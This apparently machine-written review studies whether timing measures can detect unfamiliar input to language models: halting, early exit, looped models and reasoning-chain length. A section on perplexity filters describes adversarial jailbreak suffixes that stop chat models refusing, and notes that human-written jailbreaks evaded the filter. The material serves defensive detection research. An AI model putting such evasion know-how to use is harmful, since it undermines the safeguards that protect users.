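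An experimenter could test the role of spread by giving both groups the same spread without moving their centres. If the OOD group's narrow spread caused the reversal, its average distance should then exceed the reference set's, because the groups would differ only in where their centres are.

In the one-feature example, the result of such a test depends on which group is rescaled. Stretching the OOD values around their centre until their spread is 5 gives about −0.7, −0.7, 3.7 and 3.7. Their average squared distance rises from 2.5 to 7.25, but the AUROC rises only from 0.375 to 0.5. Shrinking the reference values to a spread of 0.25 instead raises the AUROC to 1. Both changes equalise the spread, but the displacement is much larger relative to the spread when the reference values are shrunk. Either change requires knowing which texts are OOD, so the intervention can help to explain a reversal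 but can't repair a deployed detector.

### How stable are the results?

The trajectory distance was significantly better than chance on all four main tasks, but the size of the effect seems to depend on details of the calculation. The appendix analysis that gave 0.484 on HateSpeech also gave the full trajectory an AUROC of 0.651 on Jailbreak, compared with 0.850 in the main results.

The choice of features is one likely source of this instability. Saghir began with 21 candidate features and dropped those whose removal improved the distance score's AUROC or barely changed it. This selection used OOD examples, although the final detector needs none to calculate a distance. On four of the other models, the AUROC for Jailbreak ranged from 0.696 to 0.787, below the 0.850 for the model on which Saghir selected the features.

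Saghir also took 200 pairs of reference and OOD texts and replaced the output of either the attention step or the feed-forward step in the OOD text with the output from the reference text. For jailbreak prompts, replacing the attention output changed the trajectory 1.61 times as much as replacing the feed-forward output. For hate speech, the ratio was 0.78. The paper presents this as evidence that unusual structure mainly involves attention, while unusual content mainly involves the feed-forward networks.

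The two results are statistically significant, but the evidence for a general division is weaker. The same experiment found no significant difference for ToxicChat or Spam. A separate measurement on hate speech found larger effects in attention than in the feed-forward step in 19 of the 28 layers, which suggests the opposite pattern.

Prompt length may also explain one of the jailbreak findings. In the five heads that mattered most, attention entropy was on average 0.74 nats higher for jailbreak prompts, which the paper interprets as a form of vigilance. But the jailbreak prompts were 3.2 times as long, which alone would raise entropy by about 1.17 nats in a head that spreads its attention evenly. These heads also put more weight on words such as "ignore" and "prompt", which is more specific evidence that they respond to the content.

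### From harmful text to nonsense

Saghir's study is unusually careful about length, but it is the work of a single independent researcher on fairly small models. It also tests some competing methods outside their original setting. For example, Wang and colleagues designed trajectory volatility for output on mathematical problems, and Saghir tested it on very different tasks, where it averaged 0.524. This low result is a reason not to use trajectory volatility as a general prompt detector without further tests, but it doesn't contradict the original findings on mathematics.

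Some of the labels are also questionable. One of the paper's examples of hate speech is a tweet saying that a trade union "fights against [hate] in various municipalities". If many of the labels are wrong, both the distance score and the labelled classifier will perform closer to chance.

Calculating the features also takes time. On one graphics card, an ordinary forward pass took 86.3 milliseconds, and computing a larger set of 39 features raised the total to 432.1 milliseconds. Most of the extra time came from calculations on the main processor, which better software could probably shorten. The same test recorded only 74.7 milliseconds when the model also saved its internal states and attention weights. Saving more data should not make a pass faster, so at least part of that 13.5% difference probably comes from how the passes were timed.

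The largest gap for this question is that none of the four main tasks includes random tokens, shuffled sentences or invented words. The toxic messages, jailbreak prompts and spam they use as OOD text are mostly meaningful language. Nonsense might displace the trajectory features much more, which would make it easier to detect.

Nonsense text might also be unusually uniform. Natural prompts vary in subject, style and purpose, while strings of random tokens do not. If the trajectories of these strings formed a tight cluster, their distance scores could be too low, as they are for the OOD group in the one-feature example. Researchers could check this by reporting the centre and spread of the trajectories for each kind of nonsense, at matched token counts, alongside the AUROC.

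## Do models that can vary their computation spend more on unfamiliar input?

Some models can run a different number of steps for different inputs, so an experimenter can count the steps instead of inferring them from internal states. The count depends on the stopping rule. When a prediction is uncertain, one rule can stop the model early while another keeps it running. Models that write out their reasoning produce much longer replies to some unanswerable questions, but unanswerable questions are not necessarily unfamiliar.

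### Learned halting

Recurrent networks are an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a state forward. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) lets the network take several steps on each item and adds a halting unit, which produces a value between 0 and 1 after every step. The network stops once the sum of these values reaches 0.99.

| Step | Halting value | Running total | Weight in the output |
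|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 0.20 |

The network stops after N = 4 steps. The last step's weight is the remainder, R = 1 − 0.80 = 0.20, so the weights add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the four steps' outputs. If the first halting value had been 0.995, the network would have stopped after one step.

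Without a cost for time, the network would tend to keep going for as long as possible. Training therefore minimises

prediction error + τ × (N + R), summed over the sequence

where τ is a time penalty that the experimenter chooses. The example above costs 4.2τ. Roughly speaking, another step pays off only if it reduces the prediction error by more than τ.

If the next character is a random digit, the best possible prediction gives each digit a probability of 1/10, and the average surprisal is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, however many steps the network takes. Extra steps add to the penalty for computation without improving the prediction, so a network with enough training on random digits should learn to stop early.

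Graves saw this pattern when he trained networks to predict Wikipedia's raw text one byte at a time. The networks took more steps at the spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops. In a passage with two ID numbers, surprisal and entropy were high on the digits, but the number of steps did not rise. Graves therefore suggests that computation time may distinguish structure from noise better than surprisal or entropy.

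The evidence is one plot from one network, and the ID numbers were unpredictable but familiar. Raw Wikipedia files contain many such numbers, so the network had many chances to learn that extra steps don't help with them. It would have had no such training on a new kind of gibberish, so the halting unit could use either more or fewer steps than usual.

The time penalty also determines whether the number of steps reflects difficulty. In one task, the network had to decide whether a list contained an odd or even number of ones. The number of steps grew roughly in line with the length of the problem when penalties were moderate, but when they were high it stayed almost constant and the error rate rose instead. In another task, some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single logical operation, the easiest case.

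Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, applied the same halting rule separately at each position in a transformer that reuses one layer. On simple stories with questions, the model averaged 2.3 steps per position when the answer depended on one fact, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three. The stories that required three facts were also much longer, although the model halted after one or two steps at many of their positions. It had trained on all these question types, so the result links step count to difficulty within familiar material.

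*Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) notes that later designs often left out adaptive computation time. It quotes the 2021 paper on PonderNet, a successor, which called the mechanism "notably unstable" and sensitive to its time penalty.

### Early exit by confidence

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, compared three ways for a model to decide when to stop before its last layer. After each layer, the model calculates a confidence score and exits if the score reaches a threshold. The score can be

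- the gap between the two highest next-token probabilities
- the cosine similarity between the current state and the previous layer's state
- the output of a small classifier trained to predict whether the current top token matches the final one.

Suppose the threshold for the probability gap is 0.5. If the two leading tokens have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.10 at layer 3, the gap is 0.60 and the model exits. After a string of random tokens, the two leading probabilities might be 0.04 and 0.03 at every layer, so the model would run every layer. But if the hidden state had stopped changing direction by layer 3, the cosine rule would let the model exit there.

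Schuster and colleagues tested the rules on a version of T5, a model with one stack of layers for reading the prompt and another for writing the reply. They set the thresholds so that each rule met the same limit on how far the output could differ from the full model's. The table gives the average number of writing layers used per token, out of eight.

| Task | Probability gap | Cosine similarity | Classifier |
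|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 2.62 | 7.97 | 4.51 |
| Translating English to French | 1.76 | 2.84 | 2.97 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 1.03 | 2.00 | 1.37 |

On news summaries, one rule used about a third of the layers and another used nearly all of them. Tightening the limit from 0.25 to 0.1 raised the probability-gap rule's use from 2.62 layers to 5.73 on the same task. An ideal rule that exited as soon as the top token matched the full model's choice would have needed about 1.5 layers. Most of the layer count therefore reflected how conservative the rule was.

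The position of a token can also affect its count. For summaries and translations, the researchers lowered the probability-gap threshold as the reply went on:

threshold at token t = 0.9λ + 0.1 exp(−4t/N)

where λ is the base threshold and N is the maximum reply length. With λ = 0.8, the required gap falls from 0.82 at the start to about 0.72 at the end. A long reply could therefore have a lower average count than a short one even if its tokens were equally hard to predict.

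The design also limits what the count could reveal about a prompt, because T5 reads the whole prompt with all its reading layers and can stop early only while writing the reply. The researchers guarantee similar output only for new prompts from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, so the model might exit early with a poor answer on an OOD prompt. A model could be highly confident even on nonsense. For example, a confidence rule would probably have stopped Gupta and colleagues' classifiers early on alphabetically sorted sentences.

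### Looped models

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) introduced Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that ran its central block of layers 32 times on average during training. Huginn has no halting unit. It can instead stop when the next-token distribution changes very little from one loop to the next. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

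KL = Σ p(i) ln(p(i)/q(i))

where p and q are the distributions after two successive loops, and the cut-off is 0.0005. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If their probabilities move from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.52 and 0.48, the divergence is 0.0008 and the model continues. If they move only to 0.51 and 0.49, it is 0.0002 and the model stops, although the two tokens are still almost tied.

This rule responds to nonsense differently from a confidence rule. If the predicted distribution were flat and didn't change from loop to loop, a confidence-based model would run to its last layer, but Huginn would stop almost at once. If the prediction kept shifting between unlikely tokens, both would keep running.

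On questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Huginn converged faster on high-school mathematics than on logical fallacies or moral scenarios. The difference could come from difficulty, wording or prompt length. Another result in the same paper suggests that the amount of context matters. On a set of science questions, accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples. Worked examples make a question's format more familiar, yet accuracy kept improving for more loops when the prompt included them.

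Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, returned to learned halting with Ouro, a pair of models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that run up to four loops. After each loop, a gate gives a probability of exiting, provided the token has not exited already. The chance of having exited by loop n is

1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ)

and the model stops at the first loop where this reaches a chosen threshold q. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three loops, the totals are 0.20, 0.60 and 0.84, and the fourth loop brings the total to 1. The token stops at loop 2 if q is 0.5, at loop 3 if q is 0.8, and at loop 4 if q is 0.9. The gate's output is the same in all three cases.

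Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary training pushes the gate towards always using the maximum number of loops. Later loops get more of the training signal, which improves them and leads the gate to give them still more probability. To prevent this, they add a training term that rewards spreading the gate's probability over several depths. *CHASE* (2026) uses a similar term in a different type of looped model. If a gate did collapse to one depth, every input would get the same loop count, and the AUROC for detecting OOD inputs from that count would be exactly 0.5.

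### Would Ouro's gate stop on noise?

In a second stage of training, Zhu and colleagues fix the language model's weights and train only the gate. For each token, they measure how much the latest loop reduced the loss, which is the surprisal of the actual next token. They call this improvement I and set it to zero if the loss went up. The gate's target probability of continuing is

1 / (1 + exp(−50 × (I − 0.005)))

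An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99. If a loop brings no improvement, the target is 0.44, which only slightly favours stopping.

Random text could push the target higher, because the probability the model assigns to a random token is likely to drift up or down by chance from one loop to the next. Suppose the loss is equally likely to fall or rise by 0.1. The average gain is zero, but the target is 0.99 for a fall and 0.44 for a rise. The gate doesn't have access to the next token, so it can at best learn the average target, 0.71, which favours continuing. Under Graves's method, by contrast, the gains and losses would cancel, leaving only the penalty for the extra step.

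This calculation uses an invented size for the fluctuations and doesn't cover nonsense that differs from the training data. But it shows that two learned stopping rules, both meant to avoid wasted computation, can respond to noise in opposite ways.

Experiments from 2026 support the idea that loop counts are informative about ordinary problems. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) tested Ouro and Huginn on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Letting each token stop separately gave higher accuracy than using the same average number of loops for every token. *LoopCD* (2026) lists the tokens it classifies as hard in Huginn's answers to 600 of these problems, and many are common ones such as numbers, arithmetic operators and punctuation. A detector that treated a high loop count as a sign of unfamiliar text might therefore flag ordinary arithmetic.

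Some looped models can't vary their number of loops. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) reports that Nanbeige-4.2-3B, which uses two loops and has no early exit, produced degenerate text and scored zero when the experimenters stopped it after one loop.

### Longer chains on questions with missing information

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Each token requires another pass through the model, so anyone with access to the text can count the passes by counting the tokens.

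Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, tested how reply length changes when a question has no determinate answer. They removed one necessary number from each of 582 GSM8K problems. For example, a problem might ask how far James runs in a week without stating how often he runs. They gave the original and altered problems to five ordinary language models and seven reasoning models. The table shows average reply lengths in tokens for some of these models. The last column gives the share of altered problems on which the model pointed out the gap and declined to answer or asked for the missing information.

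| Model | Complete problem | Number removed | Identified the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (ordinary) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 (ordinary) | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B (ordinary) | 148 | 131 | 53.8% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B (reasoning) | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |

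All seven reasoning models wrote longer replies when a number was missing from a problem, and all five ordinary models wrote slightly shorter ones. Each altered problem is a little shorter than the original and has almost the same wording, which rules out longer prompts and large changes in wording as explanations. On harder competition problems, the reasoning models again wrote more, but so did three of the five ordinary models.

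Two other reasoning models, S1.1 and QwQ, have the same average lengths as each other for complete problems on both datasets (1,896 and 5,037 tokens). This is probably a copying error, so the size of the increase is uncertain for at least one of them. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote the extra text even though it usually noticed the problem. Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o to check each paragraph of the chains for doubts about whether the question had a solution. Such doubts appeared in DeepSeek-R1's chains for 95.5% of the altered problems, on average in about the second paragraph, yet in its replies the model identified the gap only 16.5% of the time. Paragraphs in S1.1's replies were also more similar to one another when a number was missing, which suggests that much of the extra length was repetition. An operator who can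 read the chain might therefore learn more from its second paragraph than from its total length, if such doubts are rare on sound questions.

The averages don't show how well length would identify individual faulty questions. Suppose 95% of the chains on faulty questions have the same lengths as ordinary ones, about 1,000 tokens, while the other 5% fall into a loop and run to 32,000. The average rises to 2,550 tokens, but the AUROC is only 0.525. If instead every chain grew by the same factor of about 2.5, length could separate the groups well.

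### Chain length in unfamiliar mazes

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, varied familiarity more directly than studies of missing-premise problems, which vary whether a question has an answer. They trained a transformer with about 380 million parameters, starting from random weights, to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training data was 500,000 mazes, all generated by one method, Wilson's algorithm, and each paired with a written record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had solved it. The length of that record measures exactly how much work a maze requires.

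On 1,000 new mazes from Wilson's algorithm, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and the length of its chain broadly followed the length of the A* record. The relationship was looser on mazes from other methods, and it disappeared for two of them, Searchformer-style and Drunkard. The model did worst on 100 grids with no walls, solving only five. On some of the easiest of these, it kept producing text until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

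Palod and colleagues conclude that chain length depends on a problem's distance from the training data, not on its difficulty. Their results show only that chain length stops following difficulty when mazes become unfamiliar. A detector needs chains that get consistently longer, or consistently shorter, as mazes become less familiar. If the lengths on Searchformer-style and Drunkard mazes scatter over the same range as on familiar mazes, the AUROC could be close to 0.5. The evidence consists of scatter plots without correlation coefficients, from a small model that learned to imitate a search record.

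The open grids are better evidence that unfamiliar input can produce more steps, because they are easy and solvable. But the model failed on 95 of the 100 grids, so the long chains may mean that it had lost track of the procedure and couldn't produce an ending. Chain length could still flag such a failure, but only after the model had generated thousands of tokens.

Large reasoning models write more on harder questions. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) confirms this on mathematics and science benchmarks. It also finds that the length of a model's reasoning chains varies considerably when it answers the same question several times, and that the shorter chains tend to do better. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) studied questions about what characters in a story believe and found that errors clustered among extremely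 long replies, most clearly on the most complex benchmark. A very long chain therefore has several possible explanations besides unfamiliar input.

### Unfamiliar, difficult or unanswerable?

The experiments become easier to compare when these three properties are separated.

| Input | Familiar? | Difficult? | Answerable? | Effect on steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story question that needs three facts | Yes | More than with one fact | Yes | More |
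| ID number in Wikipedia's raw text | Yes | Extra steps can't help | No | No increase |
| School problem with a number removed | Mostly | No | No | More in reasoning models, slightly fewer in ordinary ones |
| Open grid | No | No | Yes | Far too many in some cases |
| Searchformer-style or Drunkard maze | No | Varies | Yes | No relation to difficulty |

Taking more steps on unfamiliar input is a real pattern, but only the experiment with open grids supports it directly. The much larger effect in commercial reasoning models occurs when a familiar kind of problem is missing information. A string of random tokens is unfamiliar and usually contains no question, so neither experiment shows how long a reasoning chain it would produce.

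It is equally plausible that models use fewer steps on unfamiliar input. The ordinary models in Fan and colleagues' experiment often replied briefly that something was missing, and a chat model may respond to gibberish in the same way. A looped model would also use fewer steps if it converged quickly on a generic prediction. But the shorter replies are evidence of early stopping on faulty questions, not on unfamiliar ones.

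The ID numbers best fit the third possibility, that the count is unrelated to familiarity. The results from the Searchformer-style and Drunkard mazes may also fit it, depending on whether their chains were longer overall.

### How training and limits change the count

A developer can change the number of steps a model takes without changing what it can recognise. The clearest example is Ouro's second training stage, which keeps the language model's weights fixed. The prediction after each loop therefore stays the same, but the new gate can stop at a different loop. Changing the threshold q has a similar effect and requires no training.

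The reward used to train a reasoning model can affect how much it computes, as Graves's time penalty does. Suppose that training gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts c points for every 1,000 tokens. If another 1,000 tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer by 2 percentage points, they are worth writing when c is 0.01 but not when it is 0.03. On an unanswerable question, no amount of text raises that chance, so the reward favours stopping if c is positive but not if c is 0.

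Fan and colleagues suspect that weak limits on length during reinforcement learning caused the long replies to faulty questions, and that training on those replies spread the pattern to other models. They tested the second idea by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's replies to formulas with undefined variables. The model then wrote much longer replies to school problems, and a difference in length appeared between its replies to complete and faulty problems. It also identified missing information less often, so better recognition does not explain the longer replies.

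*LoopRPT* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a looped model, mainly at tokens where a second model's next-token entropy is high. Random text probably contains many such tokens, so this training might change the loop count more on random text than on ordinary prose.

A limit on the number of steps can hide a difference in length between ordinary and OOD chains. Suppose three ordinary prompts produce chains of 500, 1,500 and 2,500 tokens, and three OOD prompts produce chains of 1,000, 3,000 and 8,000. The AUROC for chain length is 0.78. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, all three OOD chains and two of the ordinary ones have the same length, and the AUROC falls to 0.67. With a limit of 500, all six chains have the same length and the AUROC is 0.5.

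## What would show that a timing measure is a reliable detector?

Average settling depth or chain length can differ between nonsense and ordinary prompts and still be useless as a detector. The difference might come from prompt length, add no information beyond the model's probabilities, or be too small to classify a single prompt. A convincing case would meet the five standards below.

| Standard | Evidence that meets it | What could still be wrong |
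|---|---|---|
| The groups differ | Nonsense has a higher average score | Nonsense may have more tokens, or rarer ones |
| The difference survives controls | It remains at equal token counts, token frequencies and endings | The score may only track improbability |
| The measure adds information | It improves predictions that already use surprisal and other simple signals | The improvement may depend on labelled examples of nonsense |
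| The ranking is correct, with the direction fixed in advance | AUROC is well above 0.5 on new inputs | False alarms may still outnumber correct ones |
| The error rates are usable | A threshold set on ordinary text catches most strange inputs and raises few false alarms | The model or its users may change |

A measure that failed only the third standard would still work as a detector, but an operator could get the same warning from a simpler signal.

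### Surprisal and perplexity

The simplest signal besides token count is the probability the model gives the text. One forward pass over a prompt yields the surprisal of every token after the first, so this signal takes very little compute.

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) tested perplexity as a filter for adversarial suffixes, strings of odd text that an attacker adds to a harmful request to stop a chat model from refusing. They generated about 1,400 attack prompts with a search algorithm and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. However, some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially single words and short phrases that contained code, mathematics or misspellings.

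With the best single threshold, the filter had an F2 score of 87.2%. F2 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, giving more weight to the share of attacks caught. A classifier trained on both perplexity and token count reached 94.2%. On the test set, the classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks but none of the 23 jailbreak prompts written by people, which had normal perplexity.

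Token count helped because the suffix makes an attack long, while many ordinary prompts with very high perplexity were short. It may not help with other strange inputs, since the classifier might be unable to distinguish a short string of gibberish from a harmless short prompt.

*Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a forum post written for an AI safety course, reproduces the perplexity results and traces the effect of length to averaging. By the post's estimates, the request part of an attack has a perplexity of about 10 and the suffix, about 28 tokens long, has a perplexity of about 25,000. With a 14-token request, the average surprisal is

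(14 × ln 10 + 28 × ln 25,000) / 42 = 7.52

which gives a perplexity of about 1,840. With a 500-token request, the same suffix gives a perplexity of only 15. A fair baseline should therefore include the highest average surprisal in any short stretch of the prompt, as well as the average over the whole prompt.

The post also proposes subtracting the entropy of the next-token distribution from each token's surprisal. When a model spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits, surprisal and entropy are equal for every digit, so the difference is 0. An impossible word after "The capital of France is" would score much higher, because the model was confident about a different word. In the post's examples, which all come from GPT-2, tokens in the suffix tended to have clearly positive scores, while tokens in the request were slightly below zero.

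Entropy belongs in the baseline for timing measures too, because late settling may partly repeat what the final entropy already shows.

### Distances between internal states

Other detectors measure how far a prompt's internal states lie from those of a reference set. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tested two such scores on models with frozen weights. Both use a single vector, the average of the states of the prompt's tokens, and neither requires labels or examples of OOD text. One score is the Mahalanobis distance between this vector and the average reference vector.

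The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from the reference vectors. From this network the method estimates s(z), which points from a vector z towards places where reference vectors are more common. It then calculates

T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

where κ(z) measures how quickly s changes around z. If the reference vectors follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, then s(z) = −z and κ(z) = d, so T is the squared length of z divided by d. Typical vectors have a T close to 1. ReSCOPED flags values of T that were rare in the reference set, so it can flag a vector unusually close to the centre. A plain distance score would rank that vector as very ordinary, which is one way to get a reversed ranking.

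The table gives AUROC for both scores. In CLINC150, the OOD texts are requests outside the 150 known types. In the SST test, the reference texts are film reviews and the OOD texts come from other collections.

| Model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
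| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

On the largest model, the simple distance did as well as the more elaborate score. Shaheen and Mendelson's feature transitions between layers scored 0.739 on CLINC150. They used a different model, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that tracking features across layers is not necessarily better than measuring one position. ReSCOPED is also fast, adding about 5.4 milliseconds per prompt for Qwen3-4B on one graphics card. The main results don't control for length, which could matter for SST because its OOD texts come from different collections.

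Averaging the tokens can hide an anomaly. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, illustrate this with two-token texts. Suppose every ordinary text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average (0, 0), so no distance based on the average can separate them. AP-OOD instead learns, from reference texts alone, several directions w for weighting the tokens. For each direction, it gives token i a weight proportional to

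exp(β z(i)·w)

where z(i) is the token's state. When β is 0, all the weights are equal and the method can reproduce the Mahalanobis distance. A larger β concentrates the weight on the tokens that best match w.

Hofmann and colleagues tested this on PEGASUS, a model trained to summarise BBC news. The OOD texts in the table are articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The last column shows how many of them each score missed when the threshold let through 95% of the BBC articles.

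| Score | AUROC | OOD articles missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.417 | 78% |
| Entropy of the summary | 0.598 | 79% |
| Mahalanobis distance, article | 0.690 | 92% |
| AP-OOD, article | 0.975 | 13% |

Overall, perplexity tended to be slightly lower for OOD articles than for in-distribution ones, the reverse of what a detector needs. Yet at this threshold it caught 22% of the OOD articles, while Mahalanobis distance caught only 8%. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but an operator has to choose one. Perplexity may have been lower for OOD articles because the model gave stock replies to them. Hofmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which a summariser trained on BBC news often produced "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles, and a sentence like that could easily have low perplexity.

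AP-OOD did less well on English-to-French translation. With output-token states, its AUROC averaged 0.774 over eight OOD sets and it missed 70% of the texts, while perplexity averaged 0.723 and missed 77%. The baselines also don't include token count, which matters because a large β makes the score depend on the best-matching token, and a longer text has more chances of containing a close match.

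### Sparser states or more active features?

Two papers report findings about internal states that seem to conflict. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's final state becomes sparser on harder input, meaning that most of its squared length comes from fewer of its values. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) reports that OOD input activates more features.

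Jin and colleagues measured the sparsity of the last token's state after the final layer. Sparsity rose with the difficulty of mathematics problems, the number of answer options, the length of the context, and conflict between the prompt and what the model had learned. On 10,000 mathematics problems, the correlation with difficulty had a p-value below 10⁻¹¹⁷, but with that many problems, a correlation of only about 0.23 would produce that value. The researchers describe the effect as noisy for individual examples. Extra answer options and longer contexts also add tokens, so those two comparisons mix difficulty with length.

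A small model trained on invented facts gives more direct evidence about familiarity, because every fact has the same short form. In the largest version, after 2,500 training steps, the top 5% of values held 29.6% of the squared length for memorised facts and 30.1% for unfamiliar combinations of rules. The smaller versions showed no clear trend.

Like Shaheen and Mendelson, Suresh and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break states down into features. They trained a 25-million-parameter model on simple stories, with each character as one token, and then added typing errors that left the number of characters, and therefore the number of tokens, unchanged. When every word contained an error, the text activated nearly 30% more features in layer 6.

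The detection score adds the activity of rare features to the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the state. With errors in 20% of words, the score had an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.762 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.573 for entropy. With errors in 80% of words, the AUROCs were 0.999, 0.982 and 0.784. Typing errors also activated more features in Llama 3.1 8B, but that result is harder to interpret because a misspelled word can split into more tokens, which can activate extra features.

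The two findings do not have to conflict. Suppose a state has four values and the autoencoder's dictionary contains four features:

a = (½, ½, ½, ½), b = (½, ½, −½, −½), c = (½, −½, ½, −½), d = (½, −½, −½, ½)

| State | Share of squared length in the largest value | Combination of features | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 25% | 2a | 1 |
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 100% | a + b + c + d | 4 |

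The second state is sparser in its own values but needs more features to describe it. The studies also used different layers and different kinds of input. Calculating both measures on the same states would show whether the two changes happen together. Both measures describe states at a single layer, so neither is a timing measure, but a timing measure would have to improve on these simpler signals.

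### The texts for a complete experiment

A full test needs several kinds of unfamiliar text, all cut to the same length, such as 64 tokens.

| Text | How to make it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Take passages from the reference set | Nothing |
| Shuffled words | Reorder the words of ordinary passages | Word order |
| Invented-word sentences | Replace content words with pseudowords | Word meanings |
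| Random tokens | Draw tokens at the rates at which they occur in ordinary passages | Almost everything except vocabulary |
| New domain | Take passages on another subject, such as tax law | Subject and style |

The texts need similar token frequencies and the same last token, as well as the same token count. Shuffling meets most of these requirements if the last word stays in place and the experimenter checks that the new order hasn't changed the tokenisation. Invented words are harder to match, but the experimenter can generate a large pool and choose those that split into the same number of tokens as the words they replace, with tokens that are about as common. New-domain passages will always contain some different vocabulary, so their analysis also has to adjust for token frequency.

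A second set should match ordinary and strange texts on surprisal. The ordinary half would include improbable but sensible passages, such as lists of names or technical writing, and the strange half would include the more predictable of the shuffled and invented-word passages. Random tokens will probably have surprisal too high to match, judging by Cherepanova and Zou's measurements.

The matching should cover the highest surprisal and the average entropy as well as the average surprisal. Twenty tokens with a surprisal of 4 have the same average as 19 tokens with a surprisal of 3 and one with a surprisal of 23, so matching on the average alone would not distinguish them.

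### Running the test

The experiment should use at least three model families, with more than one size in each, because several measures have changed direction between models. All versions of a passage should go into the same data split, so that no shuffled passage in the test set has its original version in the development set.

The researchers should use the development set to choose the layer, the formula and the direction, for example "later settling means stranger text". They should then write these choices down and apply them unchanged to the test set. At least one kind of nonsense should appear only in the test set, since a deployed detector will receive kinds of input that nobody prepared for.

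To find out what timing adds, the researchers can fit two logistic regressions to the development set. The first predicts whether a text is strange from surprisal, entropy, token frequency and the distance of its internal states from the reference set. The second adds the timing measure:

log-odds of being strange = f(simpler signals) + b × timing

The two regressions should be compared on how well they predict the test set. As with the length corrections, the function f has to allow curves. Otherwise, timing could appear to add information only because it compensates for a poor straight-line fit.

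This regression uses labelled nonsense, so it tests whether timing contains extra information. The detector needs a separate test, with its threshold set using only ordinary text.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Every kind of strange text scores higher, including the surprisal-matched set, and timing improves the test predictions | Strong evidence for the claim |
| The difference disappears when surprisal matches | Timing is another measure of improbability |
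| Shuffled words and random tokens score higher, but invented-word sentences do not | Timing responds to word order, and the claim is too broad |
| The direction differs between models | There is no general rule, though an operator might calibrate one model |
| Timing separates the groups but adds nothing to the simpler signals | The shift is real but unnecessary for detection |
| Only new-domain text fails to score higher | Timing may detect nonsense but not unfamiliar subjects |

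A null result would count against the claim only if the experiment was large enough to detect a useful effect and the simpler signals worked on the same texts. If even surprisal could not identify random tokens, the experiment was probably flawed.

### How many inputs?

If a measure contains no information, its AUROC will still vary around 0.5 by chance. With m strange inputs and n ordinary ones, the standard error is

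√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

With 15 inputs per class, the standard error is √(31/2,700), or about 0.11, so about 95% of useless measures would score between 0.29 and 0.71. With 400 per class, the standard error is about 0.02 and the range narrows to 0.46–0.54.

Trying many measures makes small samples more misleading. If a researcher tests 20 independent useless measures, there is a 64% chance that at least one falls outside the 95% range. A language model has dozens of layers and often hundreds of attention heads, so a search through them can easily involve more than 20 comparisons.

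### When strange inputs are rare

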